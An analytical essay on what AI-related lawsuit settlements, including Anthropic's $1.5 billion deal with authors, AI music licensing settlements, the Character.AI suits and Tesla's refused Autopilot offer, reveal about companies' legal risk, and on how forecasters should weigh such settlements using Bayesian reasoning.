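Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 over Books3, a collection of pirated books. During discovery, their lawyers learned that the company had also downloaded books from two pirate sites, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The downloads came to about seven million files, according to the *Declaration of Court Appointed Class Counsel Rachel Geman and Justin A. Nelson* (Geman and Nelson, 2025). They were the only part of the case that outsiders had not known about, and the lawsuit made them public before any settlement.

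In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled on summary judgment that Anthropic's copying of three authors' books to train AI models was fair use, and so was its scanning of printed books it had bought. He held that downloading pirated books and keeping them in a permanent library was not fair use, at least on the evidence so far. On 17 July he certified a class of people who owned the copyright in the pirated books. Until then the suit had covered only the three authors' own work, and damages for ten books at the legal maximum of $150,000 each would have come to $1.5 million. Certification expanded the suit to almost half a million books.

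| 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 May | The two sides first discuss mediation; talks with a first mediator fail |
| 23 June | Fair use ruling |
| 14 July | Anthropic asks for permission to appeal that ruling early |
| 17 July | Alsup certifies the class |
| 31 July | Anthropic asks the Ninth Circuit to review the certification |
| 11 August | Alsup refuses to pause the case |
| 19 August | Full-day session with a second mediator |
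| 25 August | The two sides sign a binding term sheet |
| 29 August | Discovery due to close |
| 1 December | Trial due to start |

The two sides failed to agree before the three rulings and settled two weeks after the last one, which fits models in which parties settle after learning new information. But Anthropic still had two requests pending that could have stopped the trial. The claim would have been worth more if the Ninth Circuit had refused to intervene and less if it had agreed to, so the settlement price is an average over those outcomes.

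Anthropic also had reasons to settle when it did. The plaintiffs' lawyers were preparing to question its chief executive under oath, and Alsup was about to decide disputes over attorney-client privilege, the right to keep legal advice confidential. That advice could have mattered a great deal because the size of the award depended on whether Anthropic had copied willfully. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic paid to keep the advice out of court, since a company with harmless files and a weak legal position would have settled at the same moment.

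Avoiding reputational harm seems a weaker reason for Anthropic to have settled. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Files Emergency Appeal to Delay AI Copyright Trial* (2025) reports that in mid-August the company told the Ninth Circuit its reputation would suffer when up to seven million people learned, possibly from 2 September, that they might belong to the class. After the settlement, the administrator still sent notices to about half a million potential claimants and placed about 100 million online advertisements.

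By late August neither side knew much that the other didn't. Anthropic had handed over more than two million pages, about 1.6 million of them after the class was certified. Alsup found that each side was "reasonably well informed of the true universe of facts" when it signed. The remaining uncertainty was how judges and jurors would treat those facts.

### What $3,109 a book implies

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 books, or $3,109 each. Besides the usual range of statutory damages, from $750 to $30,000 a work and up to $150,000 for willful copying, the law allows as little as $200 if the copier reasonably believed the copying was lawful. Dividing the payment by each possible award gives four different "probabilities of losing":

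| Assumed award per book | When it would apply | Total for the class | Payment divided by total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | Innocent copying, minimum | $96 million | 1,555% |
| $750 | Ordinary copying, minimum | $362 million | 415% |
| $30,000 | Ordinary copying, maximum | $14.5 billion | 10.4% |
| $150,000 | Willful copying, maximum | $72.4 billion | 2.1% |

The first two results are impossible as probabilities, but they still reveal something about how Anthropic saw its risk. Anthropic would not have paid four times the $750 minimum if it had been sure that the minimum was the most it could lose. It must have seen a real chance of a much larger award, or put a very high value on ending the case. Since $750 is also the most common award in copyright cases, an analyst who used past awards to estimate J would have been badly wrong.

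A higher figure than the one in the last row of the table has also circulated. Before the settlement, Anthropic warned of statutory damages upwards of $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval*. Seven million files at $150,000 each come to $1.05 trillion, and the payment is 0.14% of that. But many of the files were duplicates, others lacked a timely copyright registration, and only 482,460 books met the conditions for the class. The lowest and highest estimates in the press therefore differed partly because people were counting different things.

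Defense costs explain little of what Anthropic paid, so the settlement was not a nuisance payment. The class lawyers valued all their time, including future work, at about $27 million. Even if Anthropic would have spent five times that much to finish the case, the minimum chance of losing implied by the settlement, assuming a $30,000 award, falls only from 10.4% to 9.4%.

Risk aversion also makes little difference. Suppose Anthropic's owners would have found each halving of their wealth equally painful, and the company was worth the $183 billion investors valued it at that September. With the $150,000 award, the minimum then falls from 2.1% to 1.6%. The size of the assumed award changes the minimum far more than either correction.

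The payment also does not separate the chance of losing from the size of the loss. Suppose Anthropic thought it had a 70% chance of being held liable, and that a jury would then have a 90% chance of awarding the $750 minimum per book and a 10% chance of awarding $37,700. A trial would cost about $3,110 a book on average. Now suppose Anthropic put its chance of being held liable at only 20%, with the same 90% chance of the minimum but a 10% chance of the full $150,000. The average would be about $3,140. Anthropic would have paid $1.5 billion in either case, even though its estimated chance of being held liable was more than three times as high in the first.

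When Anthropic settled, the authors had not yet proved their case, according to Alsup in US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025). Only Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, so he had given the authors the benefit of every doubt. At trial they would still have had to prove their facts to a jury, and prove willfulness to get the larger awards. Many readers nonetheless took liability as given after June, and Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) described the December trial as one to determine how much Anthropic owed for the alleged piracy. If liability had been certain, p would be 100% and the payment would equal the expected award, about four times the minimum.

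Courts might also have refused to enforce a huge award. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, cited an earlier ruling that a multibillion-dollar verdict could itself raise constitutional problems. If the courts would have cut any award to $10,000 a book, the minimum chance of losing rises to 31%. So if no court would ever have made Anthropic pay $72 billion, the settlement implies that the company thought it was more likely to lose.

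### The terms besides the price

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) required Anthropic to pay $300 million after preliminary approval, $300 million after final approval and two payments of $450 million, the last as late as September 2027. The later payments would come due sooner if Anthropic raised at least $5 billion from investors, or went public and raised at least $10 billion. They carried interest at the three-month Treasury bill rate, which is much less than a young company would normally pay to borrow.

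A company that settles on these terms wants to conserve its cash. Anthropic was completing a $13 billion funding round when it signed, and the agreement expressly excluded that round from the events that would speed up payment. Landes observed that a pending suit makes it harder to raise money, and that applies here. Without a settlement, investors would have had to guess at a loss between $96 million and $72 billion, and a known cost of $1.5 billion was easier to price. Anthropic may therefore have paid more than it expected to lose at trial.

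Another clause gave Anthropic a reason to disclose more of the books at issue. The $1.5 billion covered up to 500,000 books, and Anthropic would owe another $3,000 for each book beyond that. It could have added about 17,500 books to the final list without paying more and freed itself from claims over them. It did not, and the class lawyers took this as a strong sign that the list was nearly complete. Their inference is sound if Anthropic had checked its files carefully, since adding a book required only the work of finding it.

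### The class lawyers' account of their own risks

In March 2026 the class lawyers asked for final approval and had to explain why the authors should accept a small fraction of the maximum. Their filing, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), follows the case through each stage at which it could have failed:

- Before trial, the Ninth Circuit could have paused the case or reviewed the class certification. Alsup could have reconsidered his fair use ruling, excluded the authors' expert witnesses or broken up the class.
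- At trial, the jury could have accepted the fair use defense and awarded nothing. It could also have found that Anthropic copied innocently, which would have allowed awards as low as $200 a book.
- After trial, the judge could have cut a large award, and higher courts could have reviewed the fair use question from scratch.

The lawyers attached no probabilities to these risks. If the class had, for example, an 85% chance of reaching trial intact, an 80% chance of winning there and a 75% chance of keeping the verdict on appeal, its overall chance of being paid would have been only 51%. At those odds, the settlement of $3,109 a book equals the expected value of going to trial only if a winning class would have been awarded an average of about $6,100 a book.

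The formula also gives an estimate of what the plaintiffs expected. Lawyers who thought the class had a 51% chance of winning, and who cared only about its average recovery, would not have accepted $3,109 if they had expected much more than $6,100 from a win. They presumably did not believe that a jury would award anything near $30,000, despite headlines about hundreds of billions of dollars.

The lawyers' incentives weaken even this inference. They had put in more than 22,000 hours by December 2025 and would have earned nothing from a defeat. The judge awarded them more than $101 million, nearly four times the value of their time at their usual rates. A law firm with $27 million of unpaid work has much more to lose by continuing a case than a class member with one book, so it may accept a price that the members would refuse.

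The plaintiffs' lawyers also wrote their list of risks to persuade the judge. Once two sides agree on a deal, both want the judge to approve it, so the plaintiffs' lawyers have to stress the weaknesses of a case they had called strong. Alsup, for example, saw "almost no risk" that the main issues would undo the class certification, while the lawyers wrote that they could not discount the risk. Anthropic had the opposite incentive a month before the deal, when it wanted the Ninth Circuit to intervene. It told the court that it could owe hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Law360. Outsiders trying to estimate the actual risk should discount both accounts for what each side wanted from the court.

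By April 2026, class members had claimed 91.3% of the books, and only 350 people, with 1,802 books, had opted out, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Owners who expected much more from a separate suit could opt out. But each book brings about $2,900 after the lawyers' fees and before other expenses, commonly split with a publisher, and few writers would hire a lawyer over that amount. The low number of opt-outs shows that the deal was better than the alternative for most members, but not that the price matched the strength of their claims.

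### Whether the deal showed doubt about fair use

Some commentators read the Anthropic settlement as a sign of how AI companies rate their legal risk on the larger question of whether they may train on copyrighted work at all. In Fortune's *Anthropic settlement with authors may be the first domino to fall* (2025), Luke McDonagh, a law professor at the London School of Economics, said that it "might be the first domino to fall". Bloomberg Government's commentary *Anthropic Settlement Has Historic Implications* grouped the settlement with recent rulings against fair use defenses and suggested that developers may stop litigating as they become more likely to lose.

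Anthropic gives a different explanation. Its deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, said in July 2026 that the company settled after a landmark ruling that training on books is fair use, "which remains the law today". On this account, Anthropic had won on training and paid only for the piracy. Randy McCarthy, a lawyer quoted in IPWatchdog's *Anthropic Settlement with Authors Could Set an AI Industry Precedent* (2025), also thought a settlement became likely once the question was liability for pirated copies, which he called fairly straightforward.

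The limits of the class support Anthropic's account. Only copyright owners of books on the two pirate sites were included. Owners of books that Anthropic had bought and scanned received nothing, though it had trained on those too. If Anthropic had feared losing over training, it would have feared their claims as well. But no court had certified a class of those owners for Anthropic to settle with.

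The release is less clear-cut. In return for the money, class members gave up claims over past downloading, scanning, storage and use of the listed books, and the agreement specifically includes training. Anthropic therefore bought protection, at least for these books, in case a higher court reversed the ruling on training. But Anthropic represented that none of its commercially released models had been trained on the pirate sites' files. If so, the training claims it bought out were probably worth little.

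The release does not cover conduct after 25 August 2025 or what Anthropic's models write, and it gives no license for training. Anthropic may have accepted these limits because it was confident enough in fair use not to pay for future protection, or because it could not get a broader release. The lawyers fought hard over the scope, so Anthropic may have wanted more than it got. A court had also rejected an earlier settlement between authors and Google over scanned books because it released future claims, so even a company that feared losing in court might have had to accept a narrow release to get the judge's approval.

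Anthropic's conduct in July is slightly better evidence of confidence. It asked for an early appeal on how courts should judge copies from unauthorized sources, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Asks for Early Appeal of AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025). It wanted the Ninth Circuit to consider whether its ultimate purpose of training justified the downloads. A company that expected higher courts to condemn training would have hesitated to make that argument to them. But Anthropic also badly wanted to avoid a December trial and may have accepted the risk for that reason.

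Anthropic's settlement is weak evidence that it doubted its fair use defense, mainly because the deal had been predicted on other grounds. On 31 July 2025, Anthropic told the Ninth Circuit that class certification was pushing it to settle "notwithstanding the merits" (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute*, 2025). A week later, Authors Alliance (2025), a group that supports authors who want their work widely read, told the court that tens of billions of dollars in possible damages would probably force a settlement and leave the legal questions unanswered. The group had no obvious interest in exaggerating on Anthropic's behalf. If Anthropic had a 90% chance of settling when it doubted its fair use defense for training and an 80% chance when it trusted it, the deal should raise an outsider's estimate that it had doubts from 50% to only 53%.

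Sridhar's statement is no better as evidence, since a company with private doubts would have said the same. It also overstates the ruling, which binds no other judge. Two days after Alsup's decision, another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case but wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Bloomberg Government's commentary *An Anthropic Deal Won't Jeopardize the Affordable AI Future* points out that the settlement ended the appeal that might have resolved the disagreement. NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* reports that by July 2026 some observers saw the outcome as more of a win for AI companies than for publishers. The same payment supported both readings because most of what there was to know was already public from the earlier ruling on training.

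Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and rejected objections that the amount was too small. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several class members then appealed. PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026) reports that in October the two sides told the court they expected the first payments to go out in the week of 23 November. Some authors and publishers who opted out are suing Anthropic separately.

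### Music deals that include a license

The Bartz settlement paid only for past conduct. The settlements between record companies and AI music services are harder for outsiders to interpret because they also cover the future.

In June 2024 Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued Suno and Udio, which generate songs from written prompts. The record companies accused both services of training on their recordings without permission and asked for up to $150,000 per work. Suno acknowledged in its reply that its training data included essentially all the music of reasonable quality on the open internet, and argued that this was fair use. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. Warner settled with Udio in November and with Suno a few days later, while Universal and Sony kept suing Suno. None of the companies published the settlement amounts.

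Universal said its agreement combined a compensatory settlement with licenses for a new subscription service. Warner sold Suno the concert-listings site Songkick as part of their deal. So even if an outsider learned the total for either deal, it would combine payment for old claims with the price of future use of the music and, in Suno's case, of a website.

Suppose a music service pays a record company 100 for a release and a three-year license. If the service lost in court, it might owe 400 for past copying. If the license would normally sell for 80, then 20 of the payment settles the past copying, and the service must have put its chance of losing at 5% or more. If the license would normally sell for 40, then 60 settles the past copying, and the minimum is 15%.

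That calculation has a flaw, because the value of a license itself depends on the law. A service that was certain of its fair use defense could keep training for free. It would pay only for the extras that a license brings, such as artists' cooperation and permission to use their voices. Say those are worth 40, and that unlicensed training over the next three years would expose the service to another 80 in damages. Then the most it would pay for the whole package is

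40 + p(400 + 80)

and a payment of 100 implies that p is at least 60/480, or 12.5%. If the extras were worth 100 to the service, the payment would imply nothing about p at all. An outsider therefore doesn't need to know how the companies split the payment between past and future, but does need to know what the service would have paid for the extras alone.

A record company that expects years of license fees from an AI company may forgive most of an old claim to start the relationship. A small settlement payment is then poor evidence that the record company thought its case was weak.

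The changes to the services are better evidence of how the companies rated their legal risks than the money could be. Udio stopped letting users download the songs they made and, after customers complained, gave them only 48 hours to save their existing work. Suno agreed to replace its current models with licensed ones and to restrict downloads. These changes made the products less attractive, and a company that was nearly certain of winning in court would have been reluctant to accept them. Suno could still have had a commercial reason, because it had just raised $250 million from investors who may have cared more about peace with a large supplier of music than about the odds in court.

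### Character.AI and Google

The families who sued Character.AI settled without disclosing any amount, so none of the formulas applies. Outsiders can use only the timing, the identity of the parties and the public record.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of conversations with one of the company's chatbots. She also sued Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology that August. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead and declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the US Constitution. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google told the courts that they had agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas.

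The judge's public refusal to dismiss Garcia's suit is the best available evidence that the claims carried real legal risk. Companies often settle after such a ruling, so the settlement adds little to that evidence. The families had already made the danger public by quoting the conversations in their complaints. Two months before the settlement, Character.AI had said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters.

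Settling in four states together suggests that the companies cared about more than the individual awards. Nobody had yet won a jury trial over a chatbot's part in a user's death, and a defeat would have encouraged other families and guided other judges. Google also had its own chatbot, Gemini, to protect from such a precedent. In Che and Yi's model, a defendant that fears a bad precedent pays more than the claim is worth. With such large stakes, a small chance of losing would have been enough to produce these settlements.

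Even if a settlement amount became public, having two defendants would make it harder to infer how each rates its risk. Suppose a plaintiff who won at trial would be awarded 100. The start-up thinks it has a 60% chance of losing but could pay only 10 before going bankrupt, so it will pay no more than 6. Its rich partner thinks there is a 15% chance that a jury would hold the partner responsible, so it will pay up to 15. An outsider who saw a total of 21 would estimate the chance of losing at 21%, which matches neither company's belief.

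### The offer Tesla refused

Tesla's refusal of a $60 million settlement offer implies that it expected the case to cost less than that. In April 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo made the offer before the trial, and Tesla let it lapse. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. The refusal became public when the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the court to make Tesla pay their fees.

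If a trial would have cost Tesla another $5 million, its refusal to settle for $60 million implies that it expected to pay the plaintiffs less than $55 million on average. If it expected a loss to result in a $243 million award, it put its chance of losing below about 23%.

But Tesla did not know in advance what the jury would award. The verdict against it included $200 million in punitive damages and about $43 million in compensation, its one-third share of the $129 million in total harm. Tesla argued that a pretrial agreement limited the punitive damages to three times its share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $172 million and make the ceiling 32%. If Tesla had expected to owe at most $43 million, it would have refused $60 million even if it had been certain to lose, so there would be no ceiling. Using the actual verdict in the formula assumes that Tesla foresaw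 it, and so may make Tesla look more confident of winning than it was.

The safest inference from Tesla's refusal of the $60 million offer is that it expected a trial to cost less than that in total, whatever odds and award it had in mind. This holds only if Tesla treated the offer as final and had no other motive to fight. But Tesla had won two Autopilot trials before California juries in 2023, and it may have wanted to keep winning to discourage other claimants. In that case, it might have refused $60 million even if it expected a trial to cost $70 million.

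Florida law gave Tesla a small extra reason to accept, because a defendant who refuses a formal offer and then loses a judgment more than 25% above it can owe the plaintiffs' legal fees from the date of the offer. Tesla's refusal therefore suggests somewhat more confidence than a refusal elsewhere would.

Tesla's refusal of a $60 million settlement may have been reasonable even though it then lost a $243 million verdict. Suppose Tesla thought it had a 20% chance of losing $243 million and would spend $5 million on the trial. Its expected cost was then about $54 million, less than the settlement. A company with accurate estimates would still lose one such case in five. To tell whether Tesla misjudged its risk or was unlucky, one would need to see the offers it refused in many cases, including those it won.

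In September 2025, soon after the Miami verdict, Tesla confidentially settled two California suits over other fatal or serious 2019 crashes involving Autopilot. It had refused a large demand before the verdict, so the verdict probably led it to expect worse results from juries. But the verdict was public, so outsiders could have revised their expectations in the same way. Tesla had also settled before the verdict, reaching a confidential deal in April 2024 with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, as a trial over his death was about to start. In February 2026 the judge in Miami refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said that it would appeal, arguing that the driver alone was to blame.

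## Using settlements to forecast AI legal and regulatory outcomes

After Anthropic settled with the authors, some commentators predicted that other AI developers would start paying too, and others that courts were turning against AI training. These are separate forecasts, because a settlement can help predict the price of the next deal while giving almost no indication of how a judge will rule.

| Question | What a settlement adds | Usually better evidence |
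|---|---|---|
| Will this case settle? | Earlier deals over similar claims give a starting rate | The stage of the case and the trial date |
| For how much? | A benchmark that lawyers on both sides will use | Public facts about the size of the claim |
| Would the firm have lost? | A little, through the firm's own estimate | The last ruling before the deal |
| Will the next defendant settle? | Something, if it faces the same claim | Its own rulings, cash and stakes |
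| How will courts rule? | Almost nothing | Rulings and oral arguments in similar cases |
| Will regulators act? | Little if the deal is private, more if it is with another regulator | Complaints and officials' statements |

Even the price benchmark is hard to apply to other cases. The publishers suing OpenAI assert claims over 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). At Anthropic's price of $3,109 a book, OpenAI would owe about $34 billion, 22 times what Anthropic paid. But the works and claims differ, and the price per work would probably not stay the same for so many works.

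### From a settlement to a probability

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that a firm privately rates its case as weak, or odds of 40 to 60. If 80% of firms with weak cases settle and 65% of firms with strong cases do, the likelihood ratio is 80/65, or about 1.2. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio, giving 32 to 39, so a settlement alone raises the probability only from 40% to 45%.

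A signal that is four times as likely from a firm with a weak case as from one with a strong case would raise the probability that the firm's case is weak from about 40% to 73%. Forecasters should therefore spend most of their effort looking for something that firms with strong cases rarely do.

Settlements are even weaker evidence about the result in court than about the firm's opinion of its case. Suppose firms that rate their case as weak would lose 60% of the time at trial, and firms that rate it as strong would lose 30% of the time. The forecaster would then put the firm's chance of losing at 42% before any news, about 43.5% after learning only that it settled, and 52% after the much stronger signal. The stronger signal raises the probability that the firm rates its case as weak by 33 points, but raises its chance of losing at trial by only 10.

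The effect on another defendant's case is even smaller. Suppose the second company would lose 55% of the time if the first would have lost, and 35% of the time if the first would have won. The stronger signal then raises the second company's chance of losing only from 43% to 45%.

### Judging the likelihood ratio

A forecaster can estimate the ratio by imagining 100 firms with weak cases and 100 with strong ones, all in the same position, and asking how many in each group would have sent the signal for any reason. The shares below are invented, and each row starts again from 40%.

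| Signal | Firms with weak cases | Firms with strong cases | Likelihood ratio | 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles on any terms | 80% | 65% | 1.2 | 45% |
| Settles within weeks of a bad public ruling | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 45% |
| Pays more than twice what public facts predict | 30% | 15% | 2 | 57% |
| Accepts a costly change to a product still on sale | 20% | 5% | 4 | 73% |
| Refuses a reasonable final demand | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 18% |

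A settlement amount is informative only when compared with what the firm would pay if it had nothing to fear beyond the public record. The model by McShane and colleagues predicts that figure for securities suits, but no such model exists for AI copyright suits because there are too few deals. AP (2026) reported that Justin Nelson, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, called Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment "the largest known copyright recovery in history". Without comparable settlements, a forecaster can't tell whether a confident company would have paid much less, so the likelihood ratio for that amount should stay close to 1.

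The ratio for a settlement depends on its timing relative to public events. It should be close to 1 if the company settles just after losing a ruling, because the forecaster has already seen the ruling. It should be higher for a large payment made before any ruling by a company that has already searched its own files, and it may need to be below 1 for a small early payment.

Refusing a settlement demand is evidence of confidence only if a worried firm would have accepted it. Almost every company would refuse a demand for a trillion dollars, so that refusal has a likelihood ratio of about 1, meaning it is almost no evidence of confidence. Tesla's refusal of $60 million was more informative, but its value as evidence depends on what Tesla thought a jury might award.

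A conduct term has a ratio of 4 only if it burdens the firm. If it covers a feature the company had already dropped, the ratio is closer to 1.

The forecaster can multiply ratios only if the signals have separate causes. A payment of twice the predicted amount and a costly conduct term would together give a ratio of 8, and a probability of 84%. But a company about to raise money may settle quickly and pay generously for the same reason, so counting the speed and the amount separately would exaggerate their combined weight. Stating the uncertainty in a ratio also helps. A forecaster who thinks that a signal's ratio lies between 2 and 8 has a probability range of 57% to 84%, rather than a single estimate of 73%.

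### Cases that leave the record

Settlements also change which cases reach a ruling. At the same invented rates, if 100 firms, 40 of them with weak cases, all went to court, they would lose 42% of the cases. If 80% of the weak cases and 65% of the strong ones settled, courts would decide only 29, and the firms would lose 38% of those. If 95% of the weak cases and half of the strong ones settled, the firms would lose only 32% of the decided cases. The law is the same in all three scenarios, so a forecaster who counts rulings may think it more favorable to defendants than it is. This is trial selection again, but it has a larger effect in a new area of law, where there are few rulings to count.

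Settlements can also make forecast prices misleading as estimates of legal risk. Suppose a prediction market had asked in July 2025, "Will a court hold Anthropic liable to the authors by the end of 2026?" If traders thought the case had an 80% chance of settling, and that without a settlement Anthropic had a 60% chance of losing and a ruling had a 90% chance of coming before the deadline, the right price was 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 11%. Someone who read that price as Anthropic's chance of losing in court would have understated the traders' 60% estimate by a factor of more than five.

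A better design uses two markets, one on whether the parties will settle by a given date and one on how the court will rule. The second returns everyone's stake if the case settles. Its price still applies only to the kind of case that doesn't settle. In the example of 100 firms, a perfectly accurate price in the second market would be 38%, although the chance of losing across all the cases was 42%.

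Forecasting questions about court rulings need generous deadlines. In *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, published in January 2026, Cleary Gottlieb expected the New York court to reach summary judgment in the OpenAI cases in August. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked for it in September and that the judge had yet to take it up in mid-November. In the music publishers' first suit against Anthropic, the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported in February that the court had moved the hearing to 15 July, and later listed it for 21 October. A question that closed on 30 September would have resolved "no" in both cases for reasons unrelated to fair use.

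Court rulings also rarely provide a simple answer to a forecasting question. Judge Alsup's split ruling, for example, would have left no clear answer to a question only about whether Anthropic's copying was fair use.

### The Third Circuit's decision against Ross

The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training also reached a result that is hard to classify. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine for lawyers that it hoped would replace Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a judge's opinion. A contractor for Ross used thousands of headnotes to write about 25,000 practice questions, each with passages from real opinions rated by how well they answered it. Ross trained its software on this material.

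On 29 September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit held that Ross's copying of Westlaw headnotes was not fair use. The court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes so closely that no reasonable juror could doubt it. It wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and advertised against it, and some law firms switched. The court pointed out that Ross's software was not generative AI and only returned passages from existing opinions.

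Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, thinks it should worry generative AI companies (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. Copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in pending AI suits almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

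The case is a good example of selection. Ross had already gone out of business and nobody was using its software, so it had no product to protect and little money to settle with. Anthropic had a product and money, and its settlement ended the authors' case before an appeals court could rule on fair use. Meta's 2025 win against a group of authors had not reached an appeals court by July 2026 either, according to a scorecard by the law professor Contreras (2026). The first appellate precedent on AI training therefore came from a defendant very different from the companies most forecasters care about.

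The Ross ruling was not very hard to predict, even without Anthropic's settlement. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, had ruled against Ross in February 2025, six months before Anthropic settled, and appeals courts uphold most civil decisions they review. There were reasons for doubt. Bibas had first leaned the other way in 2023, and he called both issues in the appeal hard, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) noted. In April 2026, the same appeals court decided that a website called UpCodes was probably making fair use of copyrighted building standards. Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, thought this decision might give AI companies a way to win, though it could be hard to apply to AI.

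The oral argument in June was a better signal. The law firm Sterne Kessler wrote afterwards that Thomson Reuters seemed better placed than the owners of the building standards to show market harm, and that the UpCodes decision might be a "double-edged sword" for Ross. A forecaster who had followed the Ross case itself would have had a good idea of the outcome without knowing about Anthropic's settlement.

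### Who fought and who paid

Most large AI companies kept fighting their lawsuits after Anthropic paid, which suggests that its payment didn't show that AI companies privately expected to lose over training. OpenAI and Microsoft still argue that training is fair use because the models learn from the works and don't reproduce them, and the judge has accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, Hendrix reports. Rijo reports that OpenAI quotes the US government among its supporters. The government's brief is better evidence of its position on AI training than any private settlement.

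Meta is also fighting. It won its 2025 ruling on a record with no evidence that training had hurt the market for the authors' books (PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026)). It now faces a class action by publishers including Elsevier and Hachette, which the same judge will probably hear with the other cases against Meta (PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related* (2026)). Meta's first trial over pirated books, in a suit by Entrepreneur Media, starts on 3 May 2027 (PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026)).

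Eight months after the deal, Anthropic asked for summary judgment against the music publishers, arguing that training Claude on song lyrics is fair use and that users are responsible for any lyrics it reproduces (PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026)). At the October hearing, the judge seemed open to the fair use defense, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. If Anthropic had settled with the authors because it doubted that defense, it would have had good reason to settle with the publishers too.

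The companies that paid mostly bought rights to future use, as the music services did when they took licenses. Disney's December 2025 agreement with OpenAI combined a $1 billion investment with permission to use Disney characters in OpenAI's video generator, PYMNTS reports. Neither kind of deal helps much in judging how a company rated its chances in court. Before the Ross decision, Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* predicted that a win for Thomson Reuters would speed up licensing, but it is too early to check that prediction.

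Rulings since the deal have gone both ways. In November 2025, England's High Court rejected most of Getty Images' claims against Stability AI, which makes an image generator, while a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in German song lyrics. In the United States, six companies including Google, Apple and Anthropic persuaded a judge to split up a joint suit by a group of writers, which makes suing them more expensive (Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*). After Ross lost, a judge dismissed the publishers' second suit against Anthropic in November 2026 but let them try again (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). On 4 December, the Second Circuit revived two publishers' suit against OpenAI, which a lower court had dismissed for lack of standing, meaning a concrete injury that entitled them to sue (McDermott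 2026, *Second Circuit Gives Publishers Second Chance in Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*).

Comparing two hypothetical forecasters in September 2025 can show whether reading the deal as weakness would have helped. One treats the deal as a sign that AI companies expect to lose. The other ignores it and uses earlier rulings and the usual pace of litigation. Their forecasts can be compared by Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

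| Question | Result | "Weakness" forecast | Score | Other forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the Third Circuit reject Ross's fair use defense? | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Will OpenAI or Meta settle with its authors by mid-November 2026? | No | 60% | 0.36 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Will Anthropic settle with the music publishers by then? | No | 60% | 0.36 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Average | | | 0.25 | | 0.09 |

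The forecasts are invented, so the exact scores don't matter. The first forecaster gains a little on Ross, for a reason unrelated to the deal, and loses much more on the other two questions. The result could still change, since many cases settle just before trial and Meta's first trial is months away. But over the first 15 months, a forecaster would have done better to ignore the deal.

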